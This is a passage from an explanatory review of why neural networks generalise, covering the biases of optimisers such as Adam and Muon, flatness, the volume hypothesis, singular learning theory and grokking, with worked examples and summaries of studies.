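In that task, four symbols stand for operations on a number: A adds 5, B adds 1, C subtracts 2 and D subtracts 8. The training data contain every ordered pair of symbols except DC, with one false pair, CD, which subtracts 6 instead of 10. A network that has learned the separate operations treats CD as an exception and subtracts 10 for DC, while one misled by the false pair gives a different answer for DC. Training on every token shifted the networks towards the first solution, and the shift was stronger in deeper networks. Since DC never appears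 in training, neither version of the loss directly rewards the right answer to it.

### Doubts about flatness

Lin and colleagues suggest that noise helped by leading to flatter minima, and they tested this by moving the trained weights in random directions. Training on every token produced a clearly flatter minimum on the task with the four operations, but the difference was much less clear on two sets of logic puzzles. Flatness did not track a large difference in behaviour on one of these sets, a version of PrOntoQA that tests models on questions whose answers are the opposite of those in training. Models trained on every token stayed close to 100% accuracy for a long time, while those trained on answers alone soon began to repeat memorised answers.

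A more basic objection is that flatness depends on how a model encodes its function. The two versions of the w · v model make identical predictions, but one minimum is eight times as sharp as the other. Flatness alone therefore cannot explain why one function extrapolates better than another. It may still help compare networks with the same architecture, because training does not move freely between equivalent encodings. But an explanation has to connect the sharpness of a minimum to the function its parameters compute, as the proof about bracket strings does for one small network.

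### Other optimisers

Most of this theory describes plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models rarely use. Their standard choice has long been Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter separately. Without the running averages, Adam moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses only the sign of the slope. In the example with two weights, that changes the solution again:

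| Training method | Final weights | Prediction on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (4, 0) | (4.2, 0.4) | 8 |
| Gradient descent on differences of squares, tiny start | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| Simplified Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

A simplified version of Adam finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar bias for a class of deeper networks, if the step size shrinks during training and Adam is run without the small constant that normally stabilises it.

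An optimiser with a different bias can produce networks that do better on unfamiliar inputs. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), small networks trained with gradient descent separated two classes with a straight boundary, even where a curved one was better. Networks trained with Adam learned a curved boundary and were more accurate, including under some changes in the input distribution.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The strengths of these patterns are the matrix's singular values. Gradient descent changes the weights most along the strongest patterns in the gradient. Muon sets the strengths of all the patterns in its update to about 1, so weak patterns develop as fast as strong ones. DeepSeek used Muon to train its V4 model.

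Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that this speed has a drawback. In one experiment, a network connected seven input sources to seven outputs through a shared layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task was always to turn a number into the same four-part answer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. Both SGD and a simplified version of Muon fitted these perfectly, but only SGD also produced the right answers for the other 35. Simplified Muon had learned the training pairings separately instead of learning a shared rule that covered them all.

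They found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that predicted the next number in a cycle from 1 to 8. The training sequences moved forward by 1, 2 or 3, or backward by 1 or 3, but never backward by 2. Trained with SGD, the network continued sequences that moved backward by 2 almost as well as those that moved forward by 2. Trained with Muon, it did poorly on the backward-by-2 sequences.

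Evidence from larger language models is more favourable to Muon. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text and tested them on text with artificial typing errors. The models trained with Muon predicted this text better than those trained with Adam for every type of error. They also had lower perplexity after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. But the researchers gave both optimisers the same training budget without matching their losses. Muon generally learns faster, so its models may simply have been better predictors overall. The paper does prove that Muon reaches a larger average margin than Adam at equal loss in a one-layer classifier.

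These findings may be compatible. Weak patterns may help a model recognise a misspelled word when the strongest cue is missing, while an unseen pairing requires one rule that covers several cases. Dragutinović and colleagues show that which optimiser does better can depend on the data. They trained image networks on handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel whose position also indicated the digit, and then tested them without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel had been faint, because the digit's shape was the stronger pattern, and worse when the pixel had been bright.

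Small details of an optimiser can change its bias. Muon approximates the equalised strengths with a few rounds of a fast calculation. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that in linear classification, this approximate version converges to the same kind of maximum-margin solution as ordinary gradient descent. The exact version converges to a different one. Theorems about an idealised optimiser may therefore not hold for the one that developers run.

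The comparison with SGD also has limited practical value, because nobody yet knows how to train large language models reliably with it. An experiment that swaps optimisers shows that the choice of optimiser can matter, but not whether networks would tend towards simple solutions without the optimiser's influence.

### True and false inferences from the same bias

The same bias can produce sensible extrapolation in one case and errors in another. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies what a language model infers from new facts. If fine-tuning includes the statements that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris, the model may infer that Raul speaks French. If "speaks French" is replaced with "codes in Java", the model may infer just as readily that Raul codes in Java.

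The researchers fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data about made-up people. Each dataset linked five facts to five further attributes. The models saw both the fact and the attribute for 20% of the people and only the fact for the rest, and were then tested on the missing attributes. The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best. A model that picked at random among the five attributes would average 2.

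| Link in the fine-tuning data | Average rank, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 to 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 to 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 to 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 to 1.28 |

The real link worked best, probably because the models had already learned it in pretraining. But they also learned most of the invented links, with 17 of the 20 scores for invented links below 2.

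To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer on a symbolic version of the task. In such a layer, a value matrix extracts information from a token, and an output matrix turns it into scores for possible answers. They compared this standard design with a network that replaces the two matrices with a single combined one. Both designs can represent the same functions and both reached zero training loss, but only the network with two matrices gave the right answers for the missing attributes.

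Their explanation is that gradient descent minimises a different norm in each design. With one matrix, it favours solutions with a low Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two, it favours a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The norms differ because splitting a weight into factors changes how the sum of squares grows. A single weight of strength s has a square of s². If training instead builds s as a product of two weights, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2s, which grows in proportion to s rather than s². The differences of squares in the two-weight model led to the smallest sum of absolute values for much the same reason.

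A small table of scores shows why the choice of norm matters. The training data determine three of the entries, and q is the unknown one:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | q |

The Frobenius norm is 1.73 with q = 0 and 2 with q = 1, so a bias towards a low Frobenius norm favours q = 0 and leaves Raul's language missing. The nuclear norm is 2.24 with q = 0 but only 2 with q = 1, because the table then consists of a single pattern that both people share. A bias towards a low nuclear norm therefore favours q = 1, which fills in the missing fact.

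Huang and colleagues prove this for their one-layer model with fixed attention. In the solution with the lowest nuclear norm, the correct missing attribute leads every other answer by at least √(a/b), with this bound capped at 1, where a is the number of people per fact with a known attribute and b is the number without. Their experiment had one person with a known attribute for every three without, so the minimum lead is about 0.58. In the solution with the lowest Frobenius norm, the lead over the other possible attributes is zero. The result for two matrices does not yet cover attention that changes during training or networks with several layers, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation of how large models behave.

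The theorem holds whether or not the link is true. In the fine-tuning data, everyone in Paris with a known programming language codes in Java, just as everyone there with a known spoken language speaks French. The loss is the same whichever attribute the model gives Raul. It would penalise the false inference only if the training data included people in Paris who use other programming languages.

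## Whether the preference for simple solutions comes from the optimiser or the network

Researchers have set networks' parameters at random to see what the networks do without an optimiser's influence. If random parameters already tend to produce simple functions, gradient descent may only need to find parameters that fit the data. The network's design would then determine much of its output on inputs outside that data.

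### What random parameters compute

Each setting of a network's parameters determines a function from inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions result from far more settings than others.

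A single artificial neuron already shows this. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 possible functions, and each would have a probability of 6.25% if all were equally likely. Drawing w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero gives very different figures:

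| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.7% |
| Always 1 | 27.7% |
| Copy the first input | 4.8% |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 1.5% |
| 1 only if exactly one input is 1 | 0% |

The last function has zero probability because a single neuron cannot compute it. Larger networks can, but the functions they compute are still far from equally probable.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven such inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for about 1% of the draws. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice.

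The common functions were also simple. To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and estimated how far it could be compressed. A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions, suggests the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function of 20 bits can have a probability of up to about one in a million, and a function of 100 bits at most about 10⁻³⁰. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it allows a simple function to be rare. The theory also does not prove that a given network is biased, only what form a bias would take, so the evidence for the bias comes from the sampling.

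### How strong the bias has to be

A random network is unlikely to compute any particular complex function, but there are many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the network is about 1,000 times as likely to compute a function of 120 bits as one of 20 bits.

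In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this matters by weakening the bias. They used ten-layer networks on the same kind of seven-input functions, with a type of neuron for which larger random weights produce more complex functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs.

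Networks with small starting weights did well when the target function was simple. Those with large starting weights did much worse, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger starting weights also worsened results on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. These experiments do not fully separate the effect of the network's design from that of the optimiser, because the starting weights also affect how gradient descent behaves.

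Mingard and colleagues compared the trained networks with a calculation that leaves out gradient descent. It starts with the probability that a network with random parameters computes each function, removes every function that makes an error on the training set, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. This is Bayes' rule with a prior set by the network's design. To a first approximation, gradient descent found simple and complex functions as often as the calculation predicted.

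The prior may determine how a network behaves outside the training distribution, where the loss does not constrain it. A function specifies an output for every input, so the prior can assign different probabilities to two functions that differ only outside the support of the training distribution and therefore have the same loss. In the arithmetic example, the program that outputs "0" for long numbers needs an extra exception. If the exception takes 20 bits and probabilities fall as 2^(−K), this program is about a million times less probable than the one that carries digits at any length. However, the experiments did not test such a case, since the training and test inputs came from the same distribution.

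### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradient descent. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training pictures correctly, and otherwise starts again. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters, to separate two categories from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with training sets of 2 to 32 pictures. With some weights, LeNet fits its training set but misclassifies all 10,000 test pictures, yet the networks found by guessing had test accuracy comparable to those trained with SGD.

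Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis* to explain this. It holds that parameter settings that generalise well fill much more of parameter space than settings that fit the training data but generalise badly. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the way the network turns parameters into functions. Its experiments reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

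The training sets had to be tiny because the chance of guessing a function that fits falls quickly as they grow. Coin tosses would label 32 pictures correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With 600 pictures in ten categories, random labels would all be correct once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. A bias towards simple functions improves these odds, but not enough to make guessing practical for larger sets.

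The comparison with SGD also depends on the starting weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that starting weights between −1 and 1 are too large for SGD to work well. As soon as such a network classifies the training pictures correctly, the scores for the two categories are so far apart that the loss and its gradient are almost zero, and training practically stops. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which category gets the higher score.

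They tested this with 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 networks for each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Guessing between two digits would be right about 50% of the time, so the network's design accounts for a large part of the accuracy even without an optimiser. But SGD with standard starting weights cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. It also improved almost every network that guess and check had found. SGD therefore finds the best solutions even though they must fill only a small part of the space of solutions that fit the training data.

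Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD but left guess and check mostly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers generally made guess and check worse, and SGD either stayed the same or got worse too, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general. In matrix factorisation, however, where a network fills in missing entries of a table by multiplying matrices, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check gets better with more layers and worse with greater width.

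### Does the optimiser matter less with more data?

A study that estimated volumes with larger datasets mostly supported the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how many of the possible networks had each combination of training and test accuracy.

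Their method takes a random walk through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is and is less likely to accept a move to a more common combination. The walk therefore reaches networks that picking at random would almost never find. The network had about 76,000 weights and sorted pictures into ten categories. The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training picture with the average test accuracy for gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

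| Dataset | Training pictures | Random network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. For this network, the accuracy gap between gradient descent and random networks did fall, from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. But the gap between two methods tends to narrow anyway as both approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 pictures and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4,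 so the optimiser's contribution shrank by both measures only on that dataset.

### Why good solutions could fill more space

A large network can contain a small one. If the small network fits the data, most of the large network's other weights can vary widely, as long as they have little effect on the output. A single small solution therefore corresponds to a large region of parameter space, while a solution that needs all the weights to have particular values corresponds to a smaller one.

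Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a guarantee for networks drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can closely approximate the true function, and the larger network has width W and depth D. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error rate on new examples is at most about

w · d · W · D / n,

where n is the number of training examples. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The theorem requires the true function to have a compact description as a network, and it covers only new examples from the training distribution. It also does not show that gradient descent picks solutions uniformly.

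Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies how much parameter space lies close to a solution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, explain its central measure as follows. Take a solution and let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most c higher. As c becomes small, V(c) shrinks roughly as

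V(c) ∝ c^λ.

The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance is tightened.

For example, a model with two weights might have the loss w² + v². The settings with a loss of at most c form a disc with an area of πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w², v can take any value and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ is 0.5. Reducing c by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. The theory also covers "singular" places where several such strips cross.

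The coefficient matters most for a Bayesian learner, which gives each parameter setting a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, a solution's share of the probability falls roughly as n^(−λ). If two solutions have the same loss but coefficients of 10 and 12, then after a million examples the first is about 10¹² times more probable, ignoring constants. The learner therefore favours solutions whose parameters can be set less precisely.

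Scherlis and Belrose doubt that the training of real networks follows Bayesian probabilities exactly, but they find it more plausible that the volumes of whole regions influence where training ends up. Volume also doesn't directly measure behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because V(c) includes every nearby network with a low loss on the training distribution, and those networks may give different answers outside that distribution.

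### Soft inductive biases

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that large networks can generalise well even though they can represent many bad solutions. A designer can allow a very wide range of functions while mildly favouring simpler ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. For example, someone fitting a curve could allow terms up to x²⁰ but penalise the higher ones, instead of forbidding every term above x². The model would then use the higher terms only when the data clearly require them.

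Wilson uses this principle to explain several findings that people often regard as peculiar to deep learning, such as the success of networks with far more parameters than training examples. Established theory can already describe these findings. The error bound for rules with short descriptions still holds if ln(1/P(f)) replaces k · ln 2, the term for the description's length, where P(f) is the function's probability under a prior chosen before seeing the data. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if the function it learns has a high enough prior probability.

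The bound would hold equally well for a prior that favoured complicated functions. It therefore shows that a bias helps when it matches the function to be learned, not that simplicity is good in itself. This partly answers the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues that an appeal to simplicity must explain why simplicity helps, but the explanation has to come from the world that produced the data. The bound also covers only new examples from the training distribution, so a soft bias can explain why a network does not overfit but does not guarantee that it extrapolates well.

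### When the simple solution is the wrong one

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where the usual preference for simple functions hurts. They varied the activation function, which a network applies to the weighted sum inside each neuron. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It contributes much of the preference for simple functions.

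The researchers had an algorithm learn the shape of the activation function instead of choosing it themselves. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve the network's results on validation data. Each round started with new random weights so that the activation function would also work in later training runs.

On four standard sets of images, the learned functions brought little improvement over ReLU. When the algorithm started from ReLU, it found a smooth variant very similar to one that developers already use. Other tasks gave different results:

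- When networks had to predict an image's category as a number instead of choosing among categories, learned activation functions improved accuracy and produced more complex functions.
- On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as electricity records, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes/no questions. Learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing sharp changes in the output.
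- On 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, a single learned activation function reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Their experiment on shortcuts bears most directly on generalisation beyond the training distribution. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, both parts indicated the correct label, so a network could fit the data using either. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, which is easier to recognise. When the test pictures contained a random digit and only the photograph indicated the label, the networks' accuracy was no better than chance, which was 10%.

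A different activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, so the preference for the digit was not an unavoidable effect of SGD. But with enough training, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler part. The researchers had chosen this activation function using validation pictures in which only the photograph matched the label. These pictures came from outside the training distribution, and without them nobody could have known which of the two biases was better.

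### What carries over to language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify inputs or predict single numbers. Nobody can run guess and check on a large language model. Sampling networks with zero training error also does not transfer directly, because even a perfect language model has a positive loss. Researchers would have to compare models below some loss threshold, and those models could still differ greatly on rare prompts.

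Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained model in which its predictions stay nearly the same. They used Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, and measured how far they could move its parameters in various directions before its predictions changed by more than 0.01 nats on average. From this, they estimated that random starting parameters would land in that region with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. The volume shrank during training, which they interpret as the model becoming more complex as it learned. They caution that the estimate may be far from the true value.

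They compared good and bad generalisation in an image network, but not in language models. They trained one version normally and another with an extra term that made it perform badly on a separate set of images. Both versions fitted the training data, but by the end of training the second had a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They also suggest that the Adam optimiser may partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume.

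Teney and colleagues experimented on networks simpler than transformers, but they note that other researchers have found a simplicity bias in transformers and language models too. They suggest that a transformer may combine this bias with a flexible first step, because its embedding layer can give each token any list of numbers before the rest of the network processes it. Mingard and colleagues offer the bias of random networks as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all. They treat what makes some networks much better than others as a separate question, and think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from additional biases of the optimiser.

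## Why some networks generalise long after fitting their training data

Some small networks at first answer every training example correctly but do no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they become almost perfect on the new ones too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It is a useful test case because something still moves the network towards a general rule during the delay, even though it has no wrong training answers left to correct.

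### Filling in half a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. The researchers trained it on a random half of the table and tested it on the other half.

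Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become near perfect. The loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. Another table combined rearrangements of five objects. When the training set contained 25 to 30% of this table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together in time. Some tables were too hard for the networks to generalise. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when it covered 95% of the table.

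Weight decay helped more than any other change to training. On the table of rearrangements, it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. But the million-step run on division used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation of grokking.

The held-out equations come from the same table as the training equations, so generalising to them is in-distribution. But the training loss has no term for them, so, as with unseen prompts, something other than the data must determine which of the fitting functions the network learns.

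### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network's internal computations to find out what it has learned after grokking. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each training step was an epoch, meaning one pass over the whole training set. The network fitted its training pairs quickly but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise.

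The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number adds exactly k full turns, so the wrapping round needs no separate step. The calculation has three stages:

1. The embedding layer turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
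2. The attention layer and the layer after it combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score based on
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

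For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 modulo 113. If the five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer, 37, would score 1 at each, for a total of 5. Frequency 14 alone would barely separate 37 from the wrong answer 45, which scores 0.998 there. But 45 scores much lower at two of the other frequencies, so its total is only 1.4.

Several tests support this reading of the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The network therefore relied on these frequencies, and what remained of its other calculations made its predictions slightly worse.

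### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for parts of it earlier in training. They calculated the network's loss with only the five important frequencies kept in the scores, to measure how well the general rule works by itself. They also removed those frequencies and calculated the loss on the training pairs, which indicates how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

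| Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Held-out loss | Total squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High | |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high | Fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Fall sharply |

During the long middle period of grokking, the network's weights gradually shift from memorised answers to the rotation algorithm, although its accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy on new pairs jumps when the network has already formed the algorithm and is losing the memorised answers that interfered with it.

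These measures could not have predicted the jump, since the researchers had to know which frequencies the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that researchers typically analyse the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier stages of training.

### Which solution needs smaller weights

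Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network would give up memorised answers that work perfectly on its training set. As in linear classification, the loss goes on pushing towards larger weights once every training answer is correct, while weight decay pulls them towards zero. With weight decay, training minimises

loss + (λ/2) · (sum of the squared weights),

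where λ sets the strength of the decay. The two forces balance at a minimum. A solution that produces the same scores with smaller weights is more *efficient* in the sense of Varma and colleagues, and it ends up stronger at that minimum.

In their theory, grokking requires a generalising solution that is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn, so the network memorises first and switches to the generalising solution later. These conditions produced grokking in a simulation with just two adjustable solutions. When the researchers made the generalising solution less efficient, the simulated network never generalised. When both solutions were equally fast to learn, held-out loss fell along with training loss.

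A memorising solution becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new answer and so needs larger weights to produce the same scores. A general rule for addition already covers any new training pair, so it doesn't need larger weights.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this leads to a critical dataset size. Suppose the general rule needs squared weights totalling 400 to give the right answer a score of 1, and memorising needs 0.25 for each training pair. The costs are equal at 400/0.25 = 1,600 pairs. Suppose also that scores grow in proportion to the weights, so that doubling a score quadruples its cost. The cheapest way to reach a given score is then a mixture, in which each solution contributes in inverse proportion to its cost. If the two contributions add up to 9 on every training pair, the result is:

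| Training pairs | Cost of the general rule | Cost of memorising | Score from the general rule | Score from memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 200 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3,200 | 400 | 800 | 6 | 3 |

All three networks give the right answer a score of 9 on their training pairs, so their training losses are identical. On a new pair, the memorising part gives its score to a wrong answer. The network trained on 800 pairs therefore gets new pairs wrong by a margin of 3, and the one trained on 3,200 gets them right by the same margin. Changing the strength of weight decay scales the penalties on both parts equally, so it doesn't change the critical training-set size. If doubling all the weights multiplies a network's scores by four or more, the theorem of Varma and colleagues implies that the whole score comes from the part with the smaller penalty for a given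 score.

### Tests of the critical size

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that used the rotation algorithm did not.

The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. The researchers trained a network on all pairs and then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, although training accuracy stayed perfect and no example in the subset contradicted the rule. They call this *ungrokking*. As predicted, the strength of weight decay barely affected how accuracy varied with subset size.

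The theory allows a mixture of both solutions near the critical size, so researchers looked for networks whose held-out accuracy improved late but only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs clearly ended this way. In one, accuracy settled at 83%.

The critical size is less definite than the worked example suggests. Networks that had already learned the rule still had about 70% accuracy after further training on 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which versions of each solution the network finds.

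An earlier result from Nanda and colleagues fits the theory less well. When they trained networks on addition modulo 53 with about 840 training pairs, the networks never generalised at the usual weight decay, but did when it was five times as strong. The theory could explain this if the networks were just generalising too slowly at the weaker setting, since weight decay also affects how long grokking takes.

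### From fixed features to learned ones

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, so Varma and colleagues call it incomplete. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent may have a similar effect and add to that of weight decay. Other researchers have tried to explain the delay in terms of how networks learn.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from the fact that a network behaves almost like a linear model while its weights are close to their starting values w₀:

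output ≈ starting output + (slopes at w₀) · (w − w₀).

The random starting weights determine the slopes, which act as a fixed set of features. This kind of training is called *lazy* because the network only changes how it combines these features. It can fit the training set this way, but it generalises badly if the features do not suit the task. Later the approximation stops being accurate, the network learns better features, and held-out loss falls.

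Delayed generalisation can occur when a two-layer network learns a quadratic function. With D input numbers, a "lazy" network, which barely changes its features during training, needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is about 10,000 examples versus 100. With 1,000 examples, a network that starts out lazy can therefore generalise, but only after it begins adapting its features.

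The network grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and its weights grew as it did. The same happened in a small network that learned addition modulo 23. Grokking therefore does not require the weights to shrink.

Kumar and colleagues could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a fixed number. When this number is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Raising the number lengthened the delay, and lowering it made the delay disappear. Changing it had the same effect on the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

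This suggests another interpretation of earlier evidence about weight size. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and explained it by how training and test loss vary with the size of the weights. Large starting weights also make a network lazy. Kumar and colleagues removed grokking on handwritten digits by changing only the output multiplier, so starting weight size appears to matter mainly because it affects how soon the network learns features.

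### A switch between two biases

Weight decay can still determine when a network leaves the lazy regime, and how abruptly. Lyu, Jin and colleagues prove this in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) for homogeneous networks with large starting weights and small but non-zero weight decay. Early in training, such a network behaves like the linear model with fixed features. Later it approaches a maximum-margin or smallest-norm solution, though the theorem guarantees only that the solution meets a necessary condition for being optimal.

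The switch comes at a predictable time. If the weights start at α times a standard size, weight decay shrinks them to about α · e^(−λt) after time t, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. They return to the standard size when this equals 1, so

t = ln(α)/λ.

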